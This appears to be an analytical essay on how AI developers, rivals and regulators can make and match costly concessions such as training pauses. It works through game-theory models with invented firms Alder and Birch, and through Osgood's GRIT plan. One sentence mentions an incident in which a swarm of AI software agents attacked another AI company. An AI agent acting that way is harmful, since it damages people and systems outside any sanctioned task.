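# Trust and Reciprocal Concessions Between AI Developers, Regulators and Competitors

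## The risk of moving first, and how a match is measured

A reciprocal concession is a sacrifice that one party makes in response to another party's sacrifice. Governments exchange such concessions over weapons and tariffs. In artificial intelligence, a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Any one of them can delay a training run, open its records to outsiders or bind itself to a rule before anyone else has agreed to do the same. If rivals and governments respond in kind, that first move may change how the whole industry works. If they don't, the company has given up something that its competitors have kept.

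A firm that moves first gives up mostly time and money. Frontier models are expensive to build, and firms compete for users, outside programmers and high valuations ahead of share offerings. A firm that delays a product or withholds a powerful capability may therefore give its competitors an advantage, as a columnist argued in September 2026 in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. Sharing documents carries a different risk because, unlike a delay, it cannot be undone once a rival or regulator has read them. According to *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, the side that goes first in any exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

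A developer may still have reason to go first even if nobody follows, for example if it thinks its next model could do serious harm. Other reasons depend on how others respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the hope of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and so raise each other's standards. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that some sceptics see calls for a slowdown as marketing, or as a request for protection from competition. Outsiders can rarely tell from an announcement alone which of these motives is behind it.

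Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That seems right for a party that mainly fears losing the race, but too strong for one that is more afraid of its own product.

### Who can concede what

A developer and its rival can make the same kinds of concession: time (a later training run or release), access (assessors inside the building), information (reports of their own accidents) or money (staff and computing moved from products to safety work). An observer can therefore compare their concessions, at least roughly.

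A developer and a regulator cannot trade as evenly as two rival developers can. The developer has the same four things to offer, but the regulator has no training run to postpone. It can instead offer lighter supervision, public money or legal relief, such as the waiver from competition law that Amodei thinks a collective slowdown would need, according to the Hindustan Times article. Unlike a rival, the regulator can also compel the developer to act, so a developer that opens its files a week before a new law would require it has not conceded much.

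Governments can make concessions to each other by limiting their own programmes, sharing information about accidents, admitting inspectors or relaxing trade restrictions. The Indian Express columnist finds the same trap between countries as between firms, with each country citing the other as its reason for carrying on. Relations between firms and relations between governments also affect each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

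Patell and Guest also address the objection that reassuring an adversary concedes too much. They consider only how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They argue that such restraint serves the United States itself because it makes a preventive war against it less likely. This argument applies only partly to companies. A firm whose restraint prevents an accident benefits to the extent that the accident would have harmed the firm, and much of the harm might have fallen on other people.

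### Four terms and two invented firms

Alder and Birch are two invented firms of about the same size, each with a large training run planned for the spring. On 1 March Alder announces that it will not start its run for 60 days and will spend the time testing its current model, whatever Birch does. This is a **unilateral commitment**, a promise or act of restraint that a party makes without waiting for others to agree to the same. Amodei used the phrase in this sense when he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to admit outside evaluators. He also called on governments to make other companies match it, so a party can make a unilateral commitment and still want others to do the same.

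As Alder keeps its chips idle, its promise becomes **voluntary restraint**, which means holding back from something profitable and legal. How much Alder gives up depends on what it could otherwise have done. If the supplier had delivered the chips two months late, Alder would have had no run to hold back from and would have given up nothing by making the same announcement.

Birch then postpones its own run because Alder postponed. This is a **reciprocal concession** mainly because Alder's decision caused Birch's, and that causal link is the hardest part to establish.

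By leaving its chips idle, Alder also sends Birch a **costly signal**, an act that a trustworthy party is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models reassurance between states. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. An Alder that only wanted to lull Birch into slowing down would be less willing to lose 60 days than an Alder that wanted both firms to slow. Either Alder would readily issue a press release, so Birch learns little from one.

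*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterward.

- Alder pays *sunk costs* now and never gets them back, as with the income it loses while the chips stand idle.
- *Installment costs* fall due later whatever happens. If Alder takes on outside assessors for five years, it has to house and staff them each year.
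- *Tied hands* cost nothing unless Alder breaks its word, at which point customers and officials hold the broken promise against it.
- *Reducible costs* go out at the start, but Alder can earn them back by keeping its word, as with a deposit that a third party returns on day 60.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds to AI, with examples such as public promises to test models (tied hands) and investment in testing facilities (sunk costs). It defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. The definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender can't recover a sunk cost even by keeping every promise.

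The size of the cost also matters. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands signals gained no credibility when their cost rose from zero to low, but gained a great deal when it became high. Only reducible costs helped at every level. Quek's work grew out of threats between states, where the sender wants to look resolute, whereas a developer that holds back wants to look safe. The numbers may therefore not transfer, but the warning that low-cost gestures can fail to add credibility probably does.

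Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when the other side believes the sender will uphold it. Even if the sender gave up a lot to make the commitment, that belief may fail for two reasons. The sender's power can grow until the penalty for breaking the commitment looks trivial. Its intentions can also change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want something else. Birch may believe Alder's present management completely and still wonder what Alder will do once it is a year ahead.

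### Stages of a match

A match is a response comparable in substance to the first move. It can reach four stages, and Birch passes through all of them.

| Stage | What Birch does | Date | Days since Alder's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Its chief executive calls Alder's pause wise | 2 March | 1 |
| Pledge | It promises to postpone its own run | 13 March | 12 |
| Act | The planned start passes and the chips stay idle | 10 April | 40 |
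| Act checked by outsiders | An assessor with access to Birch's computing logs reports that no run took place | 9 July | 130 |

Birch matched Alder in one day or in 130, depending on which stage is measured, so a time to match is meaningless unless the stage is given. Each stage also needs its own date, because a firm may skip stages by acting without first promising to, or return to an earlier one by withdrawing a pledge.

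In September 2026 the heads of several rival developers publicly agreed that AI development should slow, and two of them promised to let outside evaluators in. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the head of an AI governance company, who welcomed the common ground but added that "attention is not the same as implementation". In the same report, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that independent auditing remains voluntary and controlled by the companies until they settle their measures and publish them.

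The time taken to match a move is measured from the first day the other party could have known of it. For Alder, that is 1 March, when it announced the move, even if its managers had decided in January. Medical statisticians also require a clear starting date, and *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* defines survival data as the time from a well-defined date to a given endpoint. The stage of the first move matters too. If Alder has only promised to pause, and Birch promises the same a week later, Birch has matched the pledge, but neither firm has yet given anything up.

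### Partial and missing matches

Suppose Alder gives up 60 days and Birch responds by postponing its run by 30. Political scientists have found that partial matches like this are common. Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations*, uses "specific reciprocity" for exchanges of equivalent value between specified partners, and distinguishes it from a looser, diffuse kind. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) adds intermediate patterns, in which the parties care about both the value and the timing of concessions but accept an imbalance in one of them. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, review a study of great powers that found weak responses and strong inertia, so that states gave back less than they had received. A yes-or-no count would either discard such cases or treat them as full matches. It is better to record the fraction returned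 and its unit (days, computing power, or number of documents opened).

The two sides may also count concessions differently. Crescenzi and colleagues quote an explanation that the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union broke down because each side concluded that the other was exploiting its restraint. An observer who decides how to compare concessions before seeing the response is somewhat less likely to adopt one side's view of the exchange.

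Some first moves are still unanswered when the record ends. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that leaving these cases out makes the waits look too short, and so does treating the last day of the record as the day of the answer. Suppose rivals answered three first moves after 10, 20 and 30 days, and two more remain open after 200 and 300 days. The average wait is 20 days if the open cases are left out and 112 days if they are counted as answered on the last day. Even 112 is too low, because the two open waits are longer than 200 and 300 days.

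The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts every unmatched move as still waiting until observation of it ends. In this example the share still unmatched falls to 80 per cent on day 10, 60 per cent on day 20 and 40 per cent on day 30. The median wait is 30 days, and two moves in five have no match.

The method assumes that cases lost from view have the same prospects as those still being followed. *Survival Analysis Part I* states this assumption for patients. A first mover that gives up and resumes its training run breaks it, because its rival no longer has anything to match. A withdrawal therefore has to count as a separate outcome. Also, every patient eventually dies, but some concessions may never be matched, in which case the true average time to a match is undefined. The share of moves matched within a fixed period, at a named stage, is a safer figure. With a dozen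 cases or fewer, a plain list of dates is probably more informative than any curve.

### When both sides react to the same thing

A quick, similar response may not be reciprocity. In the classic model of arms races that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, a state's behaviour depends on its own past conduct, its response to the other side, and motives from outside the relationship. Only the response to the other side is reciprocity. If the same accident, lawsuit, share offering or government demand affects two firms, both may change course within days of each other, and the slower one will appear to be following the first.

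Competition lawyers face this difficulty too. In an American case about memory chips, summarised by the law firm Severson, Samsung slowed the growth of its output and two smaller competitors did the same a month later. The court saw signs that they were following Samsung, but not enough evidence of a prior agreement. It also noted that oversupply and falling prices gave each firm its own reason to cut back. The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) had already ruled, in a case about telephone companies, that parallel conduct alone is not enough to bring a conspiracy claim to trial. Independent self-interest is also the competing explanation in a study of concessions, although the researcher is looking for an open response rather than a secret agreement.

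The endorsements of September 2026 show that it can be hard to tell matching from a response to a shared cause. The leaders of four laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours, which looks like very fast matching at the lowest stage. But Berkowitz notes that this happened 51 days before the American midterm elections, while legislators were pressing for a crackdown. In his essay, Amodei also names a shared cause, the incident earlier that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He asks every frontier developer to act as if it had suffered that incident.

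Evidence about timing, other firms and past behavior can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a safety agency had sent both Alder and Birch a stern letter in late February. If Birch's planning papers from 25 February already contain the postponement, Alder's move on 1 March did not cause it. If a third firm that never received the letter also pauses after Alder does, the letter cannot explain that pause. If Birch ignored all earlier letters when no rival had moved first, Alder's move looks more important. Similar terms are weaker evidence than they seem, because Birch may have already decided to pause and then copied the 60 days from Alder's announcement.

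The strongest evidence that one firm is responding to another is conditional behaviour. If Birch says it will wait as long as Alder waits, and restarts its run soon after Alder does while the agency's demand is still in force, then Birch is responding to Alder. Often both explanations are partly true, because the agency's demand makes Birch willing to act and Alder's example settles the date and the form. The time to match then measures how fast a firm moves under both pressures, and it would be a mistake to expect the same speed without the agency's demand. Likewise, four firms that make similar announcements in the week after one accident may count as only one observation.

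## Models of when restraint is matched

Whether Birch matches Alder in keeping its chips idle depends on what Birch expects to gain or lose. Game theorists study such choices by assigning each side a payoff for every combination of actions. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI developers, so the numbers below are illustrative. The models are more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting what any firm will do.

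### Cheating that takes time to notice

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm can hold back or race. Let R be a firm's monthly payoff when both hold back, T when it races against a rival that holds back, P when both race, and S when it holds back alone, with T > R > P > S. In a single month, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would prefer R.

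Firms that face each other month after month can make their conduct depend on what they see. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and from then on races forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Each firm counts next month's payoff at δ times the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1, so holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). A firm that races in secret, and whose rival notices only after k months, collects T for k months and P from then on. That is worth

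[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well if R is no smaller than the expression in square brackets, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A side that cheats gains T − R each month until its rival notices, and its payoff drops by T − P once the rival responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the ratio of the gain to the drop is 2/4, so the bargain holds only if a payoff k months away counts for at least half as much as the same payoff today.

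Firms give less weight to a distant payoff if they are impatient or if the race may end before the payoff arrives. Suppose they discount future payoffs by 1 per cent a month, and the race has a chance h of ending each month because someone wins outright or a disaster stops it. Then the monthly discount factor is δ = 0.99 × (1 − h).

| Monthly chance that the race ends (h) | δ | Longest tolerable delay in noticing a breach |
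|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 68 months |
| 2% | 0.970 | 22 months |
| 5% | 0.941 | 11 months |
| 10% | 0.891 | 6 months |
| 20% | 0.792 | 2 months |

Suppose Alder would need nine months (k = 9) to detect a secret training run at Birch. That is fast enough to sustain the bargain if h, the monthly chance that somebody wins, is 5 per cent, but too slow if it is 10 per cent. In the second case, the firms could lower k by admitting an embedded evaluator, who might notice a secret run within weeks. They could also slow development enough to halve h, which would allow a longer k. Verification and slower progress can therefore partly substitute for each other.

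This simple game leaves out the danger that racing may pose to the racer, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example in this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it slows down, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is under 2 per cent, but it is enough to stop the leader from slowing down first.

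Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its developer releases it. During the lag before release, a developer that cheats builds up a lead, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out. Pacing fails however short the lag is when danger is low, and survives however long the lag is when danger is high. In the middle range, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, the counterpart of k. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an embedded evaluator who reports on unreleased models would shorten the lag, but this can prevent a race only if the danger lies in that middle range.

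*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a similar problem between two countries. Both pause development, and inspectors may or may not catch a secret programme in time for the other side to respond. A country that cheats gets P if it is caught in time and T if it isn't, so it gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as before. With Gan's payoffs, which in the letters used here are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1, that threshold is about 32 per cent. This is a modest standard of safety, because a country at the threshold is indifferent between complying and cheating, and if it cheats, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

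A pause in training that does not limit chip purchases gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, even if both countries comply, and a model with a constant h does not capture this. At the start of Gan's pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret with the halted leader. Computing power in data centres keeps doubling every six months, however, so a secret programme started after two years of full compliance would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. In the main example, the cost cancels out the two countries' gains from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months.

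A trigger strategy also works only if the injured side would carry out its threat. When Gan assumes much graver risks, with an 80 per cent chance that an immediate race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the exact months.

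### When both would rather hold back

In an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each get 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If Birch thinks Alder will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so holding back is at least as good when q is two-thirds or more. If Birch puts the probability at 60 per cent, it races, even though the outcome it likes best is for both to hold back.

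Some of what developers say fits this game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could truthfully give the same answers, because it also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The two games differ in whether the firm would secretly race once it was certain that the others had stopped, and chief executives are unlikely to admit that their firms would.

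A costly signal can reduce this uncertainty, as in Kydd's model of reassurance. Suppose Birch starts with a belief of 0.5 that Alder is trustworthy, meaning that it would return cooperation and not exploit it. Suppose also that 80 per cent of trustworthy firms would bear the cost of a 60-day pause but only 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, Birch's belief after seeing the pause is

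(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40/0.55 ≈ 0.73.

That clears the two-thirds threshold, so Birch holds back. If Alder had only issued a statement of support, which 80 per cent of trustworthy and 70 per cent of untrustworthy firms would issue, the belief would have risen to 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and Birch would have kept racing.

If Alder could have paused and didn't, Birch's belief falls to about 0.22. A signal that works at a starting belief of 0.5 may be too weak at a lower one. From 0.4, the same 60-day pause raises Birch's belief only to 0.64. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 0.83, which is one argument for a series of steps such as GRIT, Charles Osgood's plan for lowering hostility. But the steps may not be independent, since a firm that has set out to deceive its rival may be willing to take more than one.

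*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) found strong support for the direction of the signalling effects in laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model. The calculation above also depends on the size of these effects. If 60 per cent of untrustworthy firms would pause, instead of 30, Birch's belief would rise only to 0.57.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may face a rival that never stops, whatever happens. If both firms stop, they keep their profits indefinitely, but if both keep racing, they are heading for disaster. They have so much to gain from stopping that they need far less trust to do so. With the paper's illustrative values, both firms can be willing to stop on an agreed date even if each thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the other is rational.

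Faster detection can discourage restraint in this model, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep racing until it has proof. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which a firm believes there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Speeding up detection first eliminates the equilibrium where both stop together, and detection has to become about four times faster still before stopping first is worth the risk. At least with these values, stopping on an agreed date requires less trust than stopping first, because neither firm has to wait for the other to notice. Alder's announcement on 1 March therefore required more trust than an agreed date would have.

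### Copying a move that was misread

A grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, so people have looked for gentler rules. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score of the 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round, then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many designed with tit-for-tat in mind, and tit-for-tat won again.

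In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod credited this success to four properties. Tit-for-tat never defects first, answers a defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does, and is easy for an opponent to understand. It never outscores the opponent it is playing, but it won the tournaments because it did fairly well with almost every opponent, while more aggressive programs got stuck in mutual punishment. This result is somewhat encouraging for a developer that wants high profits, but much less so for one that mainly wants to stay ahead of a particular rival.

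The programs in these tournaments saw every move correctly. Suppose instead that Alder and Birch both play tit-for-tat, both are holding back, and Alder mistakes a surge in Birch's electricity use for a training run. Alder races the next month while Birch holds back. The month after that, each firm copies the other's last move, so Birch races and Alder holds back. They continue to take turns racing, with an average payoff of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 instead of 3, until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or set both firms racing at once.

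If errors are equally likely in both directions, two such firms will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of the four situations, however rare the errors are, and their average payoff will be 2.25. If the firms sometimes mistake restraint for racing but never the reverse, they eventually race all the time and each get a payoff of 1. Suspicious competitors who cannot see into each other's data centres are probably closer to the second case.

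A more forgiving version lets some apparent breaches pass, but if it overlooks too many, a firm can gain by cheating. Suppose Birch races for one month and then returns to restraint, and Alder overlooks a breach with probability g. Birch gets 5 in the month it cheats. In the next month it gets 3 if Alder forgives and 0 if Alder retaliates, so its expected total is 5 + 3g, against 6 for two months of restraint. Birch therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as g is no more than one-third. Alder could also ask for an explanation before it responds, but that lengthens k, the delay between a breach and the response. If the firms can tolerate a delay of only six months, a five-month inquiry would take up too much of it.

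### Races with a prize at the end

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 once, and a lower level makes it faster. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

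In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when two teams know each other's capability exactly, the leader chooses the highest safety level that the runner-up would not want to undercut. This level equals the leader's lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, the probability is 60 per cent, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. They found that more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. They also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

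That last result doesn't show that inspecting laboratories for compliance would be harmful, because the teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. The teams make no promises, and they choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh note that questions of observability and coordination over time therefore don't arise. A developer that shares its test scores but not its training schedule might get the harm of revealing its strength without the benefit of showing that it is keeping a promise.

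In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues model a race with many rounds. A safe developer bears a cost c in each round and needs W rounds to reach the prize. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, but risks a setback that affects only itself. Developers copy each other's successful strategies. When W is small and the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. Under the same conditions, safe behaviour spreads through the population only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

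At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off developing safely. Below 33 per cent, speed is better for the developers as a group, so a rule that always punishes risk-taking would do harm. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that setbacks hurt only the firm that took the risk. If they also hurt the public, caution would be best for society at a much lower risk, but the developers' own incentives would not change.

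The same group proposed a different remedy in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Developers can stay independent or join a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that break the agreement are penalised, by their peers or by an institution. In the model, this produces socially beneficial results in every scenario of a short race, because firms for which speed is harmless stay out and firms that would gain from mutual caution can rely on each other. Joining is voluntary, but someone must still detect breaches and impose a penalty large enough to deter them. A firm that expects to win the race before it is penalised has little reason to comply.

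In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development, where choosing unsafe carried a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Unsafe choices came partly from early habit, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the round-by-round payoffs for a game of this type, taken from Domingos and Han. Before counting risk, two safe players get 1.0 each and two unsafe players get 2.0 each. Restraint therefore benefits players only by reducing the risk of a later disaster, which makes the game a harder test of restraint than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

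In a less mathematical paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that favour cooperation, which correspond closely to the quantities above. High trust means a higher belief q, shared upside a larger R, low advantage a smaller T, shared downside a smaller P, and low exposure a larger S. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time by one point, in the assurance game and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with h at 5 per cent.

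| Condition | Change | Belief needed in the assurance game | Longest tolerable delay in the repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | None | 67% | 11 months |
| Shared upside | R + 1 | 50% | 22 months |
| Low advantage | T − 1 | 50% | 17 months |
| Shared downside | P − 1 | 50% | 14 months |
| Low exposure | S + 1 | 50% | 11 months |

Protecting a firm that holds back alone, for example with guaranteed government contracts, makes it easier for a nervous firm to go first, but it does not stop a firm that wants to cheat. A government that wants to encourage restraint would therefore need some idea of which kind of firm it is dealing with.

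### Unknown payoffs, many rivals and a decisive lead

Scholars disagree about which game AI developers and their governments are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any pause that the rival doesn't share then lowers security, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma by construction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same dilemma to those who favour racing, and objects that they underrate the risks, overrate the prize and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the dispute is over whether T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, is really above the 3 for mutual restraint. If racing alone is dangerous enough to pull T below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. No model can settle that, because it depends on how likely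 a disaster is and on how much the people in charge care about being first. Askell and her co-authors regard an excessive focus on relative gains as partly a misconception that better information could correct, but it may not be a misconception for a firm whose valuation depends on being ahead.

Extra competitors make restraint harder to match. If a single racer would spoil a joint pause, and Birch judges each rival separately, it needs to be 82 per cent sure of each of two rivals, or 92 per cent sure of each of five, to reach the same two-thirds confidence overall. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three laboratories take 18 months to cover the last stretch to AI that surpasses top human experts if they compete, and 69 months under a common rule. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates but keeps all the advantage of arriving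 early. When one adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. The model makes this result more likely because each laboratory picks one research share for the whole race and can't offer to wait for as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh allow such conditional behaviour and find that pacing can sustain itself, although their model has only two firms. No model seems to combine many firms, conditional promises and imperfect monitoring, which are roughly the conditions AI developers face.

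The possibility of a decisive lead is more damaging, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on the players expecting further rounds. If the prize for getting ahead raises T from 5 to 9, the longest tolerable delay at h = 5 per cent falls from 11 months to 4. If a few months of secret racing would guarantee an outright win, the cheat never faces punishment and the bargain fails. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement that would catch a defector quickly may be less stable than it looks if it also lets a country break away quickly.

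Agreements between rivals of equal strength are especially vulnerable to cheating. In Gan's model of two countries, no amount of monitoring deters equals from cheating if any lead is decisive. An agreement can hold for about a year if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it cannot start if 6 months is enough. The existence of a decisive lead is an assumption. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The cheating matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for sabotaging the other side.

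The chance that the race ends, h, probably isn't constant either. It rises as developers approach what they think is the finish, and the tolerable delay shrinks as in the first table. A bargain that was stable when h was 2 per cent may break when it reaches 20 per cent, and firms that foresee this have less reason to keep the bargain now. The effect depends on why h is rising. A growing chance that a rival wins gives each firm more reason not to wait. A growing chance of a disaster caused by their own speed gives both firms a reason to slow down, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a high enough risk of that kind sustains pacing without any monitoring. Two developers who agree about how close the finish is could therefore disagree about whether to stop.

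## Laboratory experiments on conciliatory first moves

In the models, a firm's response to a rival's restraint depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Experimenters can instead have people play a game like the prisoner's dilemma and observe how they respond to the other player's concessions. Several psychologists used such games to test GRIT, the plan that Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois set out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

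Osgood was writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, each waiting for the other to give way first. He saw the arms race as a chain of threats, each provoking the next, and thought concessions could start a similar chain. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported that he told a disarmament group the pattern of mutual build-up offered some hope. He later called his plan "an arms race in reverse", according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), which reprinted six of his rules.

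### Osgood's rules

A country that followed Osgood's plan would do seven main things.

1. **Announce the plan.** It says in public what it will do before doing it, and presents the step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without that explanation, the other side may take the concession for weakness or a trick.
2. **Carry out each step on schedule.** It keeps its word whether or not the other side has promised anything, and continues for a considerable time even if nothing comes back. Each promise it keeps is a reason to believe the next one.
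3. **Invite a response without demanding one.** The other side may reciprocate in whatever form it likes. Its leaders can accept an invitation more easily than an ultimatum, because they don't appear to be giving in.
4. **Make the steps checkable.** The other side should be able to see for itself that the step happened, since it has no reason yet to take anyone's word.
5. **Keep the means of defence.** The country never gives up its ability to retaliate, so a cheat can't do it fatal harm. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions* explains, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.
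6. **Answer exploitation in proportion.** If the other side takes advantage, the country resists just enough to undo the gain, then resumes the plan. This makes cheating unprofitable without starting a new round of escalation.
7. **Enlarge the steps when the other side returns them.** The amount at risk grows only as fast as the evidence that the other side will reciprocate.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind, from science and trade to disarmament, and in place. They were to be unpredictable until they were announced, presumably so that an opponent had no time to prepare to exploit them. He warned that allies and enemies would soon see through an insincere programme. The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that no step should be too extensive for the other side to reciprocate.

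Alder's 60-day pause would need some changes to fit these rules. Alder would announce it as the first of several steps and invite Birch to respond in its own way, perhaps by letting in assessors instead of postponing a run. It would let an outsider read its computing logs, and it would keep its chips and staff ready for a restart. If Birch used the 60 days to train in secret, Alder would start its own run but keep its safety tests. If Birch paused for 30 days in return, Alder would offer something larger next time.

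The fifth rule is the hardest to apply to companies. The United States could risk a concession because it kept its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did in return. Alder has no comparable protection if a few months' lead would let Birch win outright.

Quek's experiments suggest that small steps may also add little credibility. Osgood's plan could still work, because a long series of small steps may add up to a large sacrifice, but a firm that stops after one small step has probably gained little.

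### Playing against a script

In most GRIT experiments the other player is a script, although the subject is supposed to think it is a person. Using a script rules out a shared cause of both players' moves, because no outside accident or lawsuit can affect them both. If the experimenters assign subjects to scripts at random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the scripts.

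Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test in 1968. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma that simulated an arms race, in which players could choose how much to cooperate. Some played against a script that made small conciliatory moves and honestly announced them beforehand, and others played against tit-for-tat. A third group played in real pairs without interference. Pilisuk (2022), in *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine*, recalled that conciliation with honest announcements had done better than either alternative. He called the experiment a partial test that had shown "some efficacy".

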